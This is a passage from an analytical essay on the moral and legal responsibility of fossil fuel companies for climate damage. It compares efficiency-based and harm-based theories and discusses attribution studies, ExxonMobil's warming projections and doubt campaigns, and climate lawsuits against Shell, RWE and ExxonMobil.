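Suppose a company in Texas sells petrol to American drivers, and the resulting warming contributes to crop losses among rice farmers in Bangladesh. The American government can tax the company, but it will probably spend the money on Americans. The government of Bangladesh can help the farmers, but it cannot tax the company or its customers, so the money has to come from other Bangladeshis, many of whom are poor themselves. Heath's reply works better for a flooded town in Louisiana, because its residents live under the same federal government as the company and can vote for a programme to help them.

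Governments could close the gap by treaty. In *Carbon tax ethics*, Mintz-Woo (2023) describes an ideal carbon tax as one that is coordinated between countries, covers the full damage and pays the revenue to the people harmed. He adds that real circumstances rarely allow all this, and that national self-interest can block climate action. Future people depend even more on others' goodwill, because only a present government can invest on their behalf.

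Heath might say that when institutions are missing, governments have a duty to build them but companies have no duty to replace them. Companies are badly placed to find the victims, and $22 divided among eight billion people comes to less than a millionth of a cent each. But a company could pay the money into a fund run by a public body. Heath already asks companies to go beyond the law when governments fail to regulate pollution, so he needs to explain why they may do nothing when governments fail to compensate its victims.

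### Adding justice to efficiency

The business ethicist Abraham Singer thinks there is no such reason. As Blunden explains, Singer accepts Heath's rule against exploiting market failures and adds a parallel rule about "justice failures", in which the state does not secure a morally acceptable degree of equality. People let companies concentrate on efficiency because they expect the state to take care of equality. When it does not, Singer argues, companies should avoid profiting from the injustice and help to correct it. For example, they should not dodge taxes, and they should pay more than the market wage where that wage is intolerably low.

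Singer's examples mostly concern fairness within one country, but his argument extends easily to climate damage abroad. If a just arrangement would make the company pay $22 for the damage from each barrel, the company earns $22 of its $30 profit per barrel only because no such arrangement exists. A duty not to profit from injustice would require it to give up that $22. It could keep the other $8, which it would also have earned under fair rules.

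Blunden worries that Singer's duties may reduce efficiency too much. He divides them into duties that efficiency already supports, such as not lobbying for subsidies, duties that have no effect on efficiency, and duties that reduce it. He suggests a version of Heath's theory that adds only the duties that have no effect on efficiency. Under this version, paying wages above the competitive level would sacrifice too much efficiency, so Blunden would leave it to the state to help low-paid workers.

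Compensation for climate damage seems to pass Blunden's test. If the company already subtracts $22 when deciding which barrels to produce, sending that money to the victims does not change what it produces. But Blunden also counts it as a loss when a duty diverts money that a company would have used to compete, for instance by lowering its costs. A company that pays out $22 of every $30 while its rivals pay nothing will have less to invest. If every producer had to pay, none would fall behind for that reason. The duty is therefore easiest to square with efficiency when it applies to the whole industry, but that does not show that a very profitable company may keep all the money until such a rule exists.

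Blunden does not think theory can settle how much efficiency a society should give up for equality. He would leave the decision to democratic politics, though he worries that voters may not know enough to make it well. Foreign victims and future people would have no vote, which is also a problem with Friedman's appeal to the majority.

Endörfer and Larue make a more basic change to Heath's theory. They start from contractualism, the view that conduct is permissible if one can justify it to everyone it affects. Most trade easily meets this standard because both sides gain. When an externality is wrong, it is because it leaves third parties worse off without compensation or consent. Steelworkers might reasonably accept some air pollution that does not threaten their health in return for good jobs, but they could not reasonably accept wages too low to live on, even if those wages were efficient.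 This reasoning underlies Endörfer and Larue's narrower rule against exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm.

Endörfer and Larue present this as an improved version of Heath's approach, and it keeps his idea that trade should benefit both sides. But it is no longer an efficiency theory of what is wrong with pollution, and it comes close to the philosopher Henry Shue's principle of doing no harm. Suppose a project would earn $10 million and destroy a village's water supply, a loss of $5 million. It passes an efficiency test even if the villagers get nothing, but they would forbid it. If the project instead did $12 million of damage spread evenly over eight billion people, or less than a fifth of a cent each, it would fail the efficiency test but by itself place no severe burden on anyone.

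Their constraint also covers fewer cases than their criticism of Heath. They object that his theory lets competition ruin the grower of red apples, but her loss does not come from a market failure, so their own constraint does not protect her either. The same is true of a coal miner who loses his job because a carbon tax reduces demand for coal.

Climate damage resembles both the village and the fifth of a cent, because the total harm is severe but no single barrel noticeably harms anyone. Endörfer and Larue can condemn the sale of fuel because their view covers companies that contribute indirectly to a severe burden. But selling cooking gas to a poor family also contributes, and they would presumably want to allow it. They would have to weigh each sale's benefit to people against its share of the harm, and they only sketch how to do so. An efficiency test with weights for income gives a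 company a rough way to make that comparison, though it cannot determine what the company owes the people it harms.

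## Verdicts based on harm, rights and repair

An efficiency test compares the damage from a barrel of oil with the barrel's value. Henry Shue, a political philosopher at Oxford, asks instead whether the company could have avoided the damage. Shue (2018) made this argument to the Philippine Commission on Human Rights in *Statement of Resource Person*. The commission was investigating more than 40 fossil fuel and cement producers after typhoon survivors and campaign groups filed a petition.

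### Shue's argument

Shue accepts that a company can cause harm without doing wrong. If C trips B on an escalator and B knocks A over, B causes A's fall but only C is to blame. A producer is to blame for climate damage only if it broke a moral principle in causing the damage and could have acted otherwise.

Shue applies the principle of doing no harm. Nobody can follow it perfectly, so he restates it as a rule against unnecessary harm. A surgeon may amputate a leg, for example, if nothing else will save the patient's life. Burning fossil fuels undermines the stable climate on which farming and safe housing depend. Shue argues that this is among the worst harms anyone can do, because it threatens people's most basic rights, including the right to subsistence.

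For a long time producers could plead ignorance. Shue thinks this excuse stopped being valid in the second half of the twentieth century. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines*, the commission found in 2022 that the companies had known of the danger since at least 1965.

Producers did not have to stop selling fuel on the day they understood the harm it caused, because people needed the energy. But necessity excuses a harm only while the agent works hard to end that necessity. Shue says a producer could do this by capturing the emissions from its product or by replacing the product with energy that does not warm the climate. It could do either or both, as long as it moved as fast as possible.

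Shue argues that the companies did neither and so acquired a second duty, to clean up their mess. They should help pay for adaptation, such as sea walls, and compensate victims in proportion to the damage they knowingly contributed to. He allows limits on duties to help others, since someone who had to solve everybody's problems would have no life of her own. But a company can't escape the duty not to harm by pointing to the profit it would give up.

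The argument depends on what counts as avoidable. A company can avoid the harm from oil it has not yet extracted by leaving it in the ground, yet Shue would have let producers in 1965 keep selling for a while. The necessity he has in mind is therefore the customers' need for energy, not the company's need for revenue. The comparison with surgery is also imperfect, because the patient who loses a leg keeps her life, while a farmer who loses a crop to drought may have gained nothing from the fuel.

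Shue calls necessity an excuse, but he also says it can justify the amputation. If necessity only excused the oil companies' sales while the world had no good alternative, the companies may owe something for those years too. If it justified those sales, their debt began only when they could have offered something safer and did not.

### Certificates for stored carbon

Shue told the commission that governments should force producers to modify or replace their products, and described a scheme from a group of British climate scientists. Anyone who extracts or imports oil or gas for use in the United Kingdom would need a certificate. To keep the certificate, they would have to show that they had permanently stored a percentage of the fuel's carbon, as carbon dioxide that would otherwise have gone into the air. A public regulator would set the percentage on scientific advice and raise it over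 time. The scientists provisionally count storage as permanent if it is expected to last 10,000 years.

Suppose that capturing and storing a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $150. The barrel in the earlier example releases 0.43 tonnes when customers burn it, so the scheme would cost

percentage stored × 0.43 × $150.

That is $6.45 a barrel at 10% and $64.50 at 100%. Car exhaust is hard to capture, but the producer could instead store an equal amount of carbon dioxide from another source, such as a cement plant.

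A carbon tax would sometimes have the same effect. If the tax were $190 a tonne, producers would store the carbon without a certificate scheme, because storage would be cheaper at $150. If the damage and the tax were $51 a tonne, they would pay the tax and let their customers emit. In that case, a 100% certificate requirement would make them spend $64.50 to prevent $22 of damage, which is inefficient. Shue would probably not mind, because he does not think the right to keep harming people should depend on how cheaply one can do it.

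The scheme would also give producers a reason to make storage cheaper. Shue complains that they had invested very little in it and that costs had not fallen between 2005 and 2015. But the percentage cannot rise faster than companies can build storage, unless the regulator lets fuel sales fall.

Britain has so far relied on public money instead. The government has committed £21.7 billion over 25 years to two industrial clusters that will capture and store carbon, according to Green Alliance (2026). Oil and gas companies are developing the pipelines and storage sites. Under the certificate scheme, the cost would fall on producers, importers and their customers.

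### What the companies owe

In 2015 Richard Heede, who built the carbon majors database, and his coauthors Peter Frumhoff and Naomi Oreskes argued that responsibility for a problem falls on those who create it, particularly if they do so knowingly. In *Corporations’ Duties in a Changing Climate* (2020), the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that large companies have demanding duties to cut their present and planned emissions and to offset their past ones. She focuses on companies partly because it is hard to show that one person's emissions make a difference. In her view, a company's duties imply duties for the people who make it up, including managers, shareholders and ordinary employees.

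In *Climate Justice from Theory to Practice*, Grasso (2023) bases a more detailed account on six facts about oil companies. They contributed a large share of emissions, knew about the danger, released most of their emissions after the late 1980s, could have changed course, opposed climate policy and grew rich. As evidence that they could have changed course, he notes that the American oil industry owned or controlled the largest share of the country's solar panel production in the late 1980s.

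Not all of these facts hold for every company. Grasso writes that "some" oil companies had early knowledge and that some blocked climate policy, yet he reaches a verdict on the whole industry. Toft (2019), in *Climate Change as a Business and Human Rights Issue*, offers a way to distinguish between companies. He bases a company's duties to remedy past harm on its share of historical emissions, its culpable knowledge and what it did to reduce the harm. Its duties to prevent future harm depend on its power, privilege, interests and ability to act with others. A company that learned late and never misled anyone would have a smaller duty to remedy past harm, but it could still have large duties to prevent future harm because of its engineers and money.

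The first duty Grasso proposes is reparation, and he considers three forms of it. Restitution means giving back what one took, which makes little sense for a share of the atmosphere. Compensation makes up for victims' losses, but the payer must identify the victims and work out how much each has lost. Disgorgement only requires the wrongdoer to give up its gains. Grasso cites a precedent in which the proceeds from art that the Nazis had stolen from Jews who left no heirs went into a fund for Holocaust survivors.

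He would have oil companies pay the profits they have made since 1992 into a similar fund, because he thinks neither ignorance nor helplessness was a credible excuse after that year's Rio conference. The money would go mainly to the people most vulnerable to climate change. He would also include workers who lose their jobs in the transition, which he admits is a pragmatic choice to make the fund more acceptable.

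Disgorgement needs less information than compensation, but the amount taken has little to do with the damage. If a company gave up its whole $30 profit on the earlier barrel, the fund would receive $8 more than the victims lost if a tonne of emissions does $51 of damage, and $52 less if it does $190. Grasso would also take much more than Rendall, who lets people keep roughly what they would have earned from their next-best permissible option. And companies have already paid out much of their profit since 1992 as dividends, in many cases to people who have since sold their shares, so the present shareholders would bear the cost.

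Grasso's second duty is decarbonisation. Companies must eliminate emissions from their products as well as their operations, and those with the highest cumulative emissions must cut fastest. He favours a phase-out lasting several decades because immediate closure would hurt pensioners who depend on oil shares and leave victims with no company to pay them.

Victims would then depend on money from the product that harms them. Suppose the company sells one more barrel and gives the entire $30 to the victims. At $190 a tonne, the barrel does about $82 of damage, so the victims end up $52 worse off if no rival would have supplied the oil instead. If rivals would have supplied 80% of it, the sale adds about $16 of damage, and the victims end up $14 better off. Grasso concedes that companies with limited budgets will have to trade off reparation against decarbonisation, and that it is hard to say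 in the abstract which should come first.

### Customers and benefits

Most of the harm happens when customers burn the fuel. Toft quotes the political scientist David Victor, who objects to treating producers as villains and everyone else as victims: "we're all the users and therefore we're all guilty." Heede answers that he bears some responsibility for driving his own car, but that infrastructure largely determines such choices. Someone who lives 20 miles from work and has no bus can't do much this year to avoid driving.

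Grasso adds that individual emissions are tiny, and cites an International Energy Agency estimate that changes in personal behaviour would provide only about 4% of the reductions needed for net zero by 2050. The estimate does not establish how much customers could reduce emissions by buying a different car or heating system. He also has to be careful with the argument that individual emissions are tiny, because the emissions from each barrel of oil are tiny too, and the same reasoning could excuse the companies that sell it.

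Victor's point does not clear the producers of blame. If one person knowingly supplies poison and another pours it into a river, the second person's guilt does not make the first innocent. Shared responsibility matters more for repair, because total payments should not exceed the damage. A producer could fairly ask wealthy customers to pay part of the cost, especially those who knew the danger and had alternatives.

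Fossil energy has also brought enormous benefits, including heat for homes, power for hospitals and fertilizer used to grow much of the world's food. On Shue's principle, a benefit to one person does not by itself permit harm to another, but the harm can be necessary for a time if people cannot get the benefit any other way. This was a good defense for selling coal to a hospital in 1950, but it weakens as clean energy gets cheaper, and it is a poor defense for selling coal to a power company that could buy solar panels for the same money.

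Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, accept that fossil fuels have produced immense prosperity, but note that the companies have already been paid for it. They compare the companies to the maker of a useful drug, which is still liable if it fails to warn patients about side effects. The comparison supports a complaint about deception better than one about the sales themselves. A drug maker that warns patients can usually go on selling, because they can decide whether to take the risk. A warning on a petrol pump would not give that choice to a farmer in Bangladesh who is harmed by the emissions.

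### Tracing damage to one company

A producer can also say that it is one cause among many and nobody can show which losses it caused. Courts often ask whether a loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Callahan and Mankin try to answer that question for 111 carbon majors.

They first simulate the climate with all historical emissions, then again without the carbon dioxide and methane from one company's production and products. They then translate the difference in global temperature into changes in the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they use the past relationship between such heat and economic growth to estimate lost income. The company's contribution is the difference in losses between the two simulations. The table shows the results for 1991 to 2020 in trillions of 2020 dollars.

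| Producer | Losses from extreme heat | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 producers | 28 | 12–49 |

Heat from the top five companies' emissions reduced annual income per person by more than 1% across South America, Africa and Southeast Asia, and by less in the United States and Europe.

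The estimates leave out floods, rising seas and every other kind of damage, so the full cost is probably higher. They are also much less certain for a single event. Chevron's estimated effect on Russia during the 2010 heatwave runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. This uncertainty matters in court because a plaintiff usually sues over a particular loss.

The simulations remove a company's emissions but assume that no rival would have supplied its customers. Losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, so if rivals would have replaced 60% of Chevron's fuel, the estimated losses avoided by removing the company would fall from $1.98 trillion to about $0.8 trillion. The smaller figure is closer to what the world would have gained without Chevron, but Shue's duty to repair requires the larger one, which measures the damage done by Chevron's fuel.

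How much a company owes also depends on the date from which it is held responsible. A producer with 5% of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if we count from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977 and $2.5 trillion from 1990. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of date to lawyers and courts. In Shue's view, the date depends on when the company knew enough to act.

In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied 213 of the 226 heatwaves that an international disaster database listed between 2000 and 2023, leaving out those that didn't suit their method. They estimated how global warming had changed each heatwave's temperature and probability, then divided the effect among 180 carbon majors and other causes. Climate change made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. It raised the median temperature of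 those in the 2010s by 1.68°C, and the carbon majors accounted for about half of that.

They call 55 heatwaves virtually impossible without climate change, which made them at least 10,000 times more likely. The emissions of the smallest producer, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, were enough by themselves to raise the probability of 16 heatwaves by that factor. A very rare event can become 10,000 times more likely and still be rare, so this result does not show that Elgaugol was decisive. Suppose the yearly chance of a heatwave was one in a billion before industrialisation and is one in 50 now. A company whose emissions alone raised the chance to one in 100,000 would have multiplied it by 10,000, but would account for only 0.05% of the present risk.

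The disaster database also covers regions unevenly, with only nine of its 226 heatwaves in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Quilcaille and colleagues assign all emissions from a fuel to its producer, which they describe as a modelling choice. They also leave out the cooling effect of particles from burning fuel, which offsets about 10% of the fossil fuel sector's contribution.

*Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (2025) estimates how many heat-related deaths companies would prevent by meeting their own targets for cutting emissions. The vast majority would save at least one life. Such a company can't dismiss its emissions as negligible, even if nobody will ever know who was saved.

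### Human rights in court

Judges have been more cautious than philosophers. By May 2025, only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and none had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

In the best-known case against an oil company, the plaintiffs are seeking emission cuts rather than money. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Clark (2026), in *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell’s duty to slash emissions*, describes the ruling as the first to require a private company to scale back its climate impact. Dutch law requires companies to take care not to harm others, and the judges used human rights to decide what that duty required of Shell.

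In November 2024 an appeal court overturned the order. The judges agreed that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right and that Shell must reduce its emissions, but they could not determine what percentage a single company must cut. About 90% of Shell's emissions come from customers using its products, as Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026) notes. The court doubted that an order covering these emissions would help, because Shell could comply by reselling less of other companies' fuel and leaving that trade to its competitors.

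Shell (2026) emphasises that the court rejected all the claims, while Milieudefensie (2026), the Dutch environmental group that brought the case, emphasises that Shell already has a duty to reduce its emissions. Both are right, which shows that such a duty may change little if it doesn't specify the size of the reduction. The court's point about resold fuel is weaker for a new oil field, since rivals can replace a lost reseller more easily than a lost field.

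The Supreme Court of the Netherlands heard the case in May 2026. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Milieudefensie has filed another suit over Shell's plans to produce more gas without reducing its oil production, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands NGO files lawsuit against Shell over announced plans* (2026).

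A German case tested whether a company must pay for its share of a danger. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in the Peruvian Andes, feared that a melting glacier would cause a lake to flood his house. He asked the power company RWE to pay about half a percent of the cost of protection, matching its estimated share of industrial emissions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim because, based on the evidence, the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about 1%.

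But the judges also reasoned that German property law can in principle make a large emitter pay a proportionate share of such costs, even when it is only one cause among many and the property is on another continent. The outcome did not depend on this reasoning, which does not bind other courts. The case also did not test whether oil producers are responsible for their customers' emissions, since RWE burned the fuel itself.

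In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another and future generations. It found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state may breach this duty by failing to regulate private emitters or by licensing and subsidising fossil fuels. A state that does so may owe reparation if there is a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage. The opinion is not binding and does not decide what companies owe, but it weakens the defense that a company's conduct is acceptable because a state licensed it, since the state may have acted unlawfully in issuing the licence.

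### How the verdicts differ from efficiency

An efficiency test lets a company keep producing oil for as long as each barrel is worth more than its full cost, including the damage from burning it. Shue and Grasso want emissions to reach zero. Suppose a haulage firm can make a delivery with $70 of oil, or with an electric lorry for $100. If burning the oil does $22 of damage, efficiency favours the oil, because switching would cost an extra $30 to prevent $22 of damage. Shue's principle favours the lorry, because the harm is avoidable. If the oil does $82 of damage, both favour the lorry.

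The two approaches therefore disagree less when the estimated damage is high. They would still disagree about the last few uses of oil, for which alternatives may be very expensive. If the electric delivery cost $10,000, even Shue would presumably accept that the haulage firm had no real alternative. He then needs a limit on how much people must spend to avoid harm, and he cannot set one without comparing the cost with the damage. He could still demand much more spending than efficiency requires.

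For efficiency, past emissions matter mainly because charging for them can change incentives. Making ExxonMobil pay for oil it sold in 1995 would not prevent that oil from burning, but it might make today's companies more careful if they expect similar treatment. For Shue and Grasso, the company owes the money even if paying it changes nobody's behaviour. Shue objects to one American proposal for a carbon tax because it would also have protected companies from liability for the past. An economist could accept that protection to get the tax, but Shue thinks it would let companies keep their gains while everyone else bore the damage.

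Debts of this kind could be far larger than any company can pay. In Callahan and Mankin's data, Chevron's emissions between 1920 and 2020, including those from its customers, total 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 52 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A broad reading of Collins's duty might require Chevron to offset all of them. At an assumed $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide, that would cost about $5.2 trillion, many times what the company is worth. The bill would be much smaller if only emissions after 1992 counted, or if customers paid a share.

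A company that pays a tax equal to the damage it causes has done all that efficiency requires, and may then sell as much as it can. Shue supports carbon pricing because a high enough price might push companies to modify or replace their products, but he does not think that paying it gives them permission to violate basic rights. Someone who burns down a neighbour's house has still wronged the neighbour, even after paying for a new one. Carbon storage, unlike payment, prevents the harm. If a company permanently stores as much carbon dioxide as a barrel of oil releases from extraction to use, the barrel adds nothing to warming, and Shue has no more reason than Heath to object to the sale.

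## What the companies knew and told the public

Shue argues that a producer's debt starts when it understands what its fuel will do. In 1977, James Black, a scientist at Exxon, warned the company's management committee about the greenhouse effect.

### ExxonMobil's projections

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how well ExxonMobil's scientists had predicted global warming. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 temperature projections, dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

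Supran and his coauthors compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 16 passed (63%). In a second comparison, they measured warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trapped, so that a good climate model would not fail because of a wrong guess about future emissions, and 12 passed. Because some documents gave high and low scenarios as well as a central one, the researchers also counted each graph or table once. On that count, ten of 12 passed the first comparison (83%) and nine passed the second.

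They also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of a forecast of no warming).

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no warming scores below zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. On average, the company's projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the independent projections showed 0.19°C. The company's earliest projection, from 1977, scored lowest because it predicted too much warming.

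However, a company's blame does not depend on whether its forecasts were accurate. A manager in 1982 could not know which forecasts would come true, and he would still have had reason to act on what his scientists told him if warming had unexpectedly stopped. The projections' agreement with those of outside scientists is therefore stronger evidence against the company than their agreement with later temperatures. The company's projections were slightly less certain than the independent ones (±21% against ±16%), but they ruled out the possibility that burning fuel would cause no warming.

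ExxonMobil replies that its understanding "developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to Michigan Public (2023). The company also points to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed, according to Scientific American. The study supports this reply, since half of the 16 projections come from published papers. It would therefore be hard to accuse the company of keeping the science secret, but the reply does not address the more serious accusation that its executives told the public something else. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their work carefully. Other researchers can do so because the documents are public.

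### The doubt campaigns

An Exxon memo of 1988 set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran and colleagues compared later public statements with the company's research. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. A graph Exxon circulated to managers in 1982 implied 1.3°C more warming at the higher concentration. In 2004 the company said that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. Its scientists had predicted two decades earlier that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that researchers had detected it.

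Heede's *The Evolution of Corporate Accountability for Climate Change* (2022) describes a 1959 meeting, organised by Columbia University and the American Petroleum Institute, at which the physicist Edward Teller told 300 academics and oil executives that burning fossil fuels might melt the icecaps. BP and Shell acknowledged the problem in the 1990s, while American companies spent millions of dollars misleading Congress and the public. Hormio says the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that included ExxonMobil, spread misleading information about the science to postpone cuts in emissions. Industry campaigns also funded sceptics and attacked individual scientists.

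She cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, for the claim that the coalition set back the international climate treaty by at least ten years. Nobody can test this directly. American senators also opposed the Kyoto Protocol because developing countries would remain free to emit, an objection that does not depend on doubting the science. The campaigns probably contributed to the delay, but we can only guess how much.

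ExxonMobil says its critics have recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. That description may fit some memos, but it doesn't fit speeches and press releases. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that the company also won a trial in New York in 2019 over claims that it had misled people about climate change. That case concerned what ExxonMobil told investors, so the verdict does not settle whether the company misled customers or voters.

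Even sincere doubt would not have justified charging nothing for carbon. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage if the scientists are right and none if they are wrong. Someone in 1995 who thought each equally likely should have expected $95 of damage a tonne, or about $41 for the barrel in the earlier examples, which earns only $30. To approve the barrel, he would have had to put the chance that the scientists were right below about 37%. He could have argued for waiting a few years for better evidence, but carbon dioxide emitted during the wait would stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

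### Three separate wrongs

When a company knows its product is harmful, selling it, lying about it and lobbying against a tax are separate acts, and the main theories treat them differently.

| Act | Market failures approach | Shareholder theory | Harm-based theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling fuel known to be harmful | wrong if the fuel is worth less than its full cost | permitted if lawful | wrong once the company knows and could avoid the harm |
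| Misleading customers and voters | wrong | wrong towards customers, unclear towards voters | wrong, and adds to what the company must repair |
| Working to keep the damage unpriced | wrong | usually permitted | wrong, because it prolongs the harm |

What a company knew changes the verdict on its sales sooner under a harm-based theory than under Heath's. Exxon's early memos projected temperatures but did not estimate the damage in money. A manager who believed them in 1982 knew that the company's oil would warm the planet, but he could not calculate whether a barrel was worth the damage. Under Shue's principle, it matters only whether the harm is serious and avoidable. Heath could answer that a company that expects its product to do great damage should find out how much, and Exxon had a research department that could have tried.

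Hormio is more lenient about past sales. She would hold companies responsible for little or nothing before the 1970s and for gradually more after that, because the technology, the consensus and the political will took time to develop. But she thinks companies that spread misinformation took on extra responsibility, because they used their power in public policy, where it did not belong.

Heath treats deceiving customers as exploiting an information gap. His example of the paprika producers fits this well, because their customers would not have bought the spice if they had known about the lead. But petrol does what the driver wants and most of the damage falls on other people, so a driver who cared only about herself would have bought the same petrol even if she had known what was in Exxon's memos.

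The lie matters if she cares about others. Suppose she values a barrel at $80, pays $70, and gives the losses of outsiders a weight λ between 0 and 1. If the barrel does $82 of damage, she buys it only if

80 − 70 > 82 × λ,

so she stops buying if λ is more than about 0.12. If the company convinces her that there is no damage, she buys it whatever her λ. The deception therefore exploits the customers with a conscience, who could have bought a smaller car.

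Deceiving voters probably did more damage, but the rule about information gaps does not easily cover it, because voters are not buying anything from the company. Shareholder theorists have a similar difficulty. Friedman requires companies to compete "without deception or fraud", but Hormio doubts that this rules out the doubt campaigns. The campaigns may have served ExxonMobil's shareholders, and they also benefited its competitors. But Friedman also wants elected governments to decide what to do about pollution, and he accuses socially minded executives of bypassing voters. An executive who misleads voters about pollution interferes with that decision too, so Friedman has a good reason to condemn him even if shareholders gain.

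Under a harm-based theory, a company that deceives voters can be responsible for emissions from fuel it never sold. Suppose a company's own fuel emits 500 million tonnes a year, and its campaign delays by one year a policy that would have cut annual world emissions of 30 billion tonnes by 3%. The delay adds 900 million tonnes, nearly twice the year's emissions from the company's own fuel. The company would share the blame with everyone else who paid for the campaign, and it could argue that the others would have carried on without it.

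On Heath's view, lobbying against a carbon price is wrong even when every statement in the campaign is true, because it keeps a market failure in place. Jaworski's *Moving Beyond Market Failure* objects to how Heath classifies such conduct. Rent-seeking is the use of political influence to obtain income without producing anything of value. Jaworski argues that when it has bad results, the government has failed, not the market, and he proposes to amend Heath's approach accordingly. His objection is right about a company that obtains a subsidy in a market that was working well. But when a carbon tax is defeated, the market leaves out the damage and the government then fails to correct it, so both have failed. Heath could accept the point by adding a rule against exploiting government failures. A shareholder theorist would usually permit the lobbying if it was legal and honest.

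### Deception suits in American courts

In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, accusing them of misleading the public while profiting from unchecked sales of fossil fuels. They want the companies to help pay the costs of climate change, such as infrastructure repairs. The companies deny wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026). Colorado's highest court let the suit proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026.

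ExxonMobil and Suncor, with the Trump administration's support, argue before the Supreme Court that interstate pollution is a federal matter and that a state court may not award damages for it. The justices are not deciding whether anyone lied. According to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026), Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, answered that the suit only makes the companies "internalize a portion of the costs of their activities" and does not try to reduce emissions. That argument fits Heath's market failures approach, but it may not help Boulder. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that Boulder has a stronger claim to use Colorado law if the case is about deception and injuries in Colorado than if it is about paying for global pollution.

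Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to those against tobacco and opioid companies. The companies' lawyer replied that the tobacco suits involved more traditional claims of misrepresentation and that smokers were injured quite directly (Woodruff, 2026, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*). The harm from fossil fuels is less direct, which makes causation harder to prove, but people can suffer from a lie told to others.

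The size of the damages could depend on whom the companies deceived. Suppose climate change costs a county $100 million, and the defendants' fuel caused 5% of the warming. If deceptive advertising accounted for a tenth of their sales, and nobody would have replaced those sales, the deception cost the county $500,000. If it also delayed a policy that would have prevented a tenth of all warming, it cost the county about $10 million. To recover the larger sum, the county would have to show what legislators would have done if the companies had been honest.

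Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the Supreme Court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado decision in place (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*). The justices may also decide that they do not yet have jurisdiction. They had not ruled by 20 November 2026 (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*), and a ruling is not expected before spring 2027 (Aspen Public Radio, 2026, *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder*). A broad ruling for the companies could end many similar suits, of which there are more than two dozen by one count (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*) and nearly 60 by another (Common Dreams, 2026, *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big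 Oil Bid*).

Multnomah County, Oregon, is suing oil companies and the American Petroleum Institute for $51 billion after a 2021 heatwave in which 69 residents died. Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants* reports that a judge rejected 20 of the defendants' 21 arguments for dismissal because the county wants damages for the companies' deceptions, not for the pollution itself. New York instead passed a law to charge large oil companies for the effects of burning fossil fuels, whether or not they had deceived anyone. Andrée and his coauthors note that two federal district courts have struck it down.

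### A candid oil company

Suppose an oil company had published everything its scientists knew, warned its customers and lobbied for a carbon tax equal to the damage, but had still sold as much oil as ExxonMobil. It would resemble the AI developers that publicly warn about their own products. BP and Shell came somewhat closer to this than ExxonMobil when they acknowledged the problem in the 1990s, though they were not especially candid either. Heede attributes 43.6 billion tonnes of emissions between 1965 and 2020 to ExxonMobil, 35.6 billion to BP and 33.6 billion to Shell.

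A shareholder theorist has no remaining objection to the candid company, although its owners might ask why it lobbied for a tax on its own product. The company can also say, with much more justification than ExxonMobil, that the public chose not to charge for the damage, because the voters who made that choice knew the facts. Its customers knew them too, so those who had alternatives should bear more of the cost of repair. The company's candour still does not help victims who had no vote and bought no petrol.

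On Heath's view, the candid company can still be faulted for selling oil, because publishing the science does not reduce the damage from each barrel. But it can cite competition as an excuse, because it asked for a rule that would also have bound its rivals. That excuse covers only the oil it had to sell to survive. ExxonMobil cannot use the excuse for the years in which it opposed such rules.

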